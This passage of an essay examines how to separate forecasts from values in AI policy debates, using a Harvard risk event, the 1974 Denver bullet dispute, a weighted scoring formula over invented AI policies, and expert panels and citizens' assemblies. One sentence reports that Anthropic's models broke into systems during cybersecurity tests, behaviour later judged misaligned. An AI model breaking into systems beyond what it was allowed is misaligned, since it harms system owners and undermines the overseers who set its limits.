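Rivals can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Everyone who signed expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast may prove too cautious, because by early 2026 Kestin and Soares could point to AI systems that had made new contributions to theoretical physics.

The policies they agree on include independent safety audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and monitoring for secret, rapid advances in AI. These have fairly small drawbacks, so people with very different estimates and values can support them, and agreement on them reveals little about either camp's values. Both camps' views on a policy with larger drawbacks, such as a ten-year halt, would reveal more, but the statement doesn't discuss one.

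The statement comes closest to a difference in values on who should make important decisions. Everyone agreed that present AI systems must not control critical systems. The "AI 2027" team added that handing over some decisions might make sense once researchers have rigorously shown an AI to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that people will go on deciding how AI is used, but nobody said whether people *ought* to keep these decisions even if an AI would make them better.

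One reader asked in a comment on the statement which observations over the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The statement doesn't list any, but its authors were working on ways to measure which of the two futures is coming about.

### A guided conversation with an audience

Kestin and Soares used a format between a lecture and a debate at their Harvard event in March 2026. After Soares's 13-minute talk, Kestin raised objections collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89 of them.

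Unlike the Munk votes, the matched answers show how many people moved in each direction. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same probability range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. The average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and average confidence in these estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares see the greater confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not he was right.

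They also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Before the event, 43% had put the risk below 40%, so a risk of 40% or more was not a crux for at least 36% of the audience, who put it lower and still agreed that reducing it should be a priority.

But people can call something a priority without giving anything up for it, and nobody asked the audience what they would give up to reduce the risk. The event therefore exposed no differences in values. It would have helped to ask people, before and after, how high the risk would have to be for them to support a ten-year halt. If their risk estimates rose and their thresholds stayed the same, the event would have changed only their view of the danger. If their thresholds also fell, it would have changed their view of a halt's benefits,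 its drawbacks or how much the future matters as well, and finding out which would take further questions.

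## Asking experts for the facts and the public for the values

Another way to separate forecasts from values is to get them from different people, rather than from the same people as in a debate or a double crux conversation. Technical experts estimate what each policy would do, citizens or their representatives decide how much each effect matters, and a formula combines the answers. The best-known success of this method was in a dispute over police bullets.

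### The Denver police's bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their handgun ammunition, arguing that the conventional round-nosed bullet often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supporters said would flatten on impact, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. Opponents could also point to a draft law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). The city held public hearings, and each side turned to ballistics experts for support.

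Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976). They noticed that people were arguing over which bullet to use without first settling what a police bullet should do. Dawes wrote in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that policymakers and ballistics experts had ended up doing each other's jobs poorly.

Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered to them. There were three: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers were supposed to supply the weights but could not agree on them, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally. As a formula, the method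 is

score = *w*₁ × stopping effectiveness − *w*₂ × serious injury − *w*₃ × harm to bystanders

with each *w* equal to one third. The calculation led them to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

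The method worked so well largely because a bullet's stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depend mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. One bullet can therefore be better than another in every respect, though the argument had made it seem that a bullet must wound people more severely to stop them more reliably. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were worth considering, because for each of the others, another bullet was better on stopping effectiveness or harm and at least as good on the other. The formula would have picked one of those eight whatever weights the policymakers chose.

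Giving the three effects equal weight made avoiding harm count about twice as much as stopping an attacker, because the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical. Someone who thought avoiding harm and stopping an attacker were equally important could have objected to those weights. But the new bullet was better than the old one on all three effects, so nobody who cared about these effects had a reason to prefer the old one.

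Another advantage of a formula is that it applies the same weights every time. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe studies in which pairs of people who weighted the same clues differently had to agree on a series of judgements. Their weights gradually became more similar, but they applied the new weights inconsistently, and this caused more of their continuing disagreement than the remaining differences in their weights did.

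### Three AI policies

The same method could compare AI policies. All the numbers in this example are invented. Forecasters consider voluntary standards, licensing for the most powerful models and a ten-year halt to their development. They estimate what would happen by 2050 if a coin toss decided which policy the government adopted, so that the estimates reflect only the policy's own effects. A catastrophe means AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to take over a democracy and keeps control for at least 20 years.

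| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Average annual growth | Chance of concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Licensing | 3% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Ten-year halt | 2% | 2% | 13% |

Citizens then say what they would trade for what. Asking them to rate the importance of growth from 0 to 100 would be no use, because the answer should depend on how much growth is at stake. Suppose that they would give up one percentage point of annual growth to lower the chance of catastrophe by one point, and half a percentage point of growth to lower the chance of concentrated power by one point. Then

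score = growth − 1 × catastrophe − 0.5 × concentration of power

Licensing scores 3.5 − 3 − 5, or −4.5. Voluntary standards score −5 and the halt scores −6.5, so licensing wins.

We can test how much the citizens' values matter by keeping the forecasts fixed and varying the weight on catastrophe. Licensing ranks first at any weight from 0.75 to 3, voluntary standards rank first below that range, and the halt ranks first above it. So two citizens could differ fourfold in how much they care about catastrophe and still want the same policy.

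We can also vary the forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose sceptical forecasters put the chance at 0.2% under voluntary standards and 0.1% under either of the other policies, while worried forecasters put it at 20% under voluntary standards and at 12% and 5% under the other two. Everyone still agrees about growth and power. The table shows which policy wins.

| Forecasts of catastrophe | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 1 | Weight of 4 |
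|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Voluntary standards | Voluntary standards | Voluntary standards |
| Middle | Voluntary standards | Licensing | Halt |
| Worried | Halt | Halt | Halt |

As with the threshold rule, values decide the policy only when the forecasts are in a middle range. If a sceptic with a weight of 4 and a worried person with a weight of 0.5 exchanged weights, neither would change their policy, but if they exchanged forecasts, they would swap policies. Their disagreement about policy is therefore factual, even though their values differ eightfold. If two people shared the middle forecasts but disagreed about policy, the same test would show that their disagreement is about values.

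The example also shows that some factual disputes don't affect the choice of policy. If the forecasters added 10 points to the chance of catastrophe under every policy, all three scores would fall by 10 and licensing would still have the highest score. People who argue about the overall odds of disaster may therefore be arguing about the wrong number, because the choice depends on how much each policy would change those odds.

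A much smaller disagreement about power could change the result. If licensing carried a 12% chance of concentrated power instead of 10%, its score would fall to −5.5 and voluntary standards would win. Ball based much of his case against licensing on this kind of forecast. A difference in values could also change the result. Someone who considered lasting tyranny as bad as the catastrophe would give both a weight of 1, and voluntary standards would then win with a score of −9 to licensing's −9.5.

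### When the weights matter most

Dawes argues that people often worry too much about finding exactly the right weights. Suppose one person counts quality *Y* twice as much as quality *X*, and another does the reverse. If the two qualities are unrelated among the options, their scores will still have a correlation of 0.8.

That reassurance applies only if options that do well in one respect don't tend to do badly in the other. If *X* and *Y* have equal spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the two people's scores is

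(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

When *r* is −0.8, this is zero, so knowing one person's scores doesn't help predict the other's. AI policies may often involve this kind of trade-off, because the strictest measures against catastrophe can also slow growth and give governments more power. In the invented example, no policy is better than another in every respect. Denver could resolve its conflict by finding a better bullet because it had many to choose from. For AI, designing a licensing law that is harder to abuse might do more good than arguing about how much weight to give each value.

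Somebody also has to decide what to do when citizens disagree. Suppose everyone accepts the middle forecasts, but half the citizens give catastrophe a weight of 0.5 and the other half give it 4. The average weight of 2.25 favours licensing, which is everybody's second choice and so may be a good compromise. But a majority vote or a rule protecting the most worried citizens could give a different answer, and choosing between these rules is another value judgement. Hammond and Adelman made a similar choice for Denver when they proposed equal weights.

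### Can experts leave their values out?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, as in Douglas's comparison of hospitals with courts. Philosophers call the danger of such a mistake inductive risk.

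If Rudner is right, an expert who tells citizens that licensing "would make AI safer" has already decided for them how much doubt is acceptable. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He also pointed out that the same finding can be relevant to many decisions, and that a mistake will be worse in some than in others, so no single standard of proof could suit them all.

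Jeffrey's reply supports asking forecasters for percentages instead of verdicts. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* makes the related point that people who don't handle scientific uncertainty explicitly fail to separate facts from values, which leads to "unnecessary dispute".

Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure. This objection seems answerable, because a forecaster can give a range or say how easily new evidence would change the number. Douglas's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they calculate anything. In a 2000 paper, she described research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed malignant tumours. Counting the borderline cases as malignant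 makes a false alarm more likely but reduces the chance of missing a real danger.

AI forecasters depend on similar classifications. Anthropic first treated its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures, but later judged the behaviour misaligned. A forecaster who estimates risk by counting cases of misalignment would get different totals from the two assessments.

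Forecasters can still follow Jeffrey's advice by doing the calculation twice, once counting the borderline cases and once leaving them out. If licensing wins both times, the classification doesn't affect the decision. If the winner changes, the forecasters should show citizens both results and explain what mistake each classification could lead to.

### When people disagree about what a catastrophe is

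Jeffrey's reply assumes that everyone knows which outcome the probability refers to. This assumption is a serious problem in discussions of AI risk, as Ball and Tegmark showed by giving odds for different kinds of doom.

The solution is to ask forecasters for separate probabilities of specific outcomes, such as extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and a dictatorship that lasts 20 years, rather than the probability of "catastrophe" in general. Citizens can then decide how bad each outcome would be. People who disagree about whether tyranny counts as doom can accept the same forecasts and give tyranny different weights. Jeffrey's division of labour still works, as long as people describe the outcomes without deciding in advance which are catastrophes.

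Value judgements are harder to avoid when choosing the list of outcomes. An omitted outcome gets a weight of zero. The invented example leaves out unemployment and the welfare of AI systems, so someone who cares mainly about either should reject its result. Citizens should therefore help choose the outcomes, as Denver's policymakers did. Some outcomes are also hard to describe precisely. Two forecasters may agree about how much authority officials will hand over to AI and still disagree about whether humans will have "lost control".

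The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects experts' predictions about AI. It wanted a forecast of how likely AI progress was to be "rapid" by 2030, but reasonable people could disagree about whether that had happened, so it asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but was reworded after criticism in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

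An expert might predict 23% because they are sure that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario, or because they think there is a 23% chance that all 100 will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. The first expert is predicting a dispute over definitions, while the second is uncertain about AI. Asking about the panel's opinion makes it possible to score the forecast, but it also makes the forecast depend partly on how people will use a word.

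### Expert panels that forecast the effects of policy

The closest attempt to separate the parts of an AI policy dispute is about the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. They asked how fast AI would advance by 2030 and what would happen to the economy under slow, moderate or rapid progress. For each of six policies, participants forecast the effect on economic output and the share of people in the labour force, and separately said whether they supported the policy.

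This design shows that experts differed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so much of their disagreement about long-run growth would remain even if they all agreed on the pace of progress. Economists expected that if AI advanced rapidly, growth would be only about 3.5% a year and the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% now to 55% by 2050.

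Values are harder to isolate in the results. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% supported a job guarantee. The public supported both targeted programmes like retraining and the broader measures. The public may care more about economic security, or economists may expect the broader measures to work badly. Comparing people who made the same forecasts for a policy could help show which. If they still disagree about supporting it, their forecasts of output and employment can't be the reason. But the survey covered only those two effects of each policy, so they could still disagree about its effects on poverty or how easily governments could pay for it. The survey also didn't measure what people would give up to get those effects, so its answers about support can't replace the citizens' weights in the formula.

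Other panels have made their forecasts conditional on events instead of policies. A pilot survey by METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to consider several hypothetical scenarios and predict how much AI progress would speed up and how society would change. This can separate a dispute about whether something will happen from a dispute about what would follow if it did. The survey doesn't show which policy would help, and 18 people are too few to establish what experts in general think.

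An older exercise by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute did try to rank policies. Forecasters and subject experts considered four possible states of the world in 2030 and looked for the actions that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. Choosing that goal settled the main value question in advance. By that standard, a policy that reduced the risk slightly more than the others would rank first even if it greatly concentrated power. The ranking would be useful as one set of forecasts, provided that other forecasters estimated how the policies would affect growth and power.

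Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests giving AI forecasting systems read-only access to the leading companies' code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster within one, three, six or twelve months if a company deployed its model, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and that choice depends on values. The systems should also forecast what would happen without deployment. A 1% chance of disaster is a strong reason to block a model if the chance would otherwise be 0.1%, but a weak one if it would otherwise be 0.9%.

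### What citizens have been asked

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies could supply the weights. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, and then survey them again. In a citizens' assembly, members usually go on to write recommendations together.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law regulating algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Control groups of 273 and 67 people, who did not take part in the discussions, help separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of other events at the time. On a question that divided people evenly,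 a simple comparison with the control group would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado, so the Colorado result could show only large effects.

The poll focused on the law's proposals, which combine facts with values. One person might want landlords to be liable for a biased algorithm because they expect liability to reduce bias, while another might think the victims deserve compensation even if it doesn't. Both would support the proposal, but evidence about whether liability reduces bias should matter only to the first. The lab has also run a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the US and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, its associate director, Alice Siu, said that such deliberations would help to keep AI development "aligned with societal values". To identify those values, organisers would need to ask people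 which trade-offs they would accept, as well as which rules they like.

An Irish citizens' jury came closer to stating a value. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations about AI in healthcare, based on the belief that it "should always work alongside humans". That belief could still be a forecast that AI will make fewer mistakes with a doctor present. The organisers could have asked whether jurors would still want the doctor if AI made fewer mistakes alone, since only those who said yes would be expressing a value.

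In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center held a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that kept more of the steps separate. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the issues, objectives and proposals that the 40 members settled on, and includes a separate survey of 734 residents. Listing objectives separately is useful because people can share an objective and disagree about how to achieve it. The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, as well as 20 proposals for regulating and supporting AI. But the same citizens chose both the objectives and the proposals, so they also had to judge which measures would work, a job that ballistics experts did in Denver.

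Some consultations about AI can't represent the public's values. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting in spring 2026 of 99 stakeholders, whose interests may differ from the public's. The meeting's report recommended holding a citizens' assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project consulted 1,103 people in 69 countries and warns that the results are not a nationally representative poll. It found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. That question also mixes facts and values, since people may disagree about how well AI would decide or about what makes a decision "better".

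As of December 2026, no published exercise appears to have ranked AI policies by combining one group's forecasts with trade-offs chosen by another. Ireland may get a chance to try this. A parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to RTÉ, and repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The assembly could choose the outcomes and agree how much weight to give each before anyone proposed a policy, so that members' opinions of a particular law could not influence the weights. A separate panel would forecast those outcomes under each policy. If the organisers published the forecasts and weights, anyone who disagreed with the recommendation could change the numbers they disputed and see whether a different policy ranked first.
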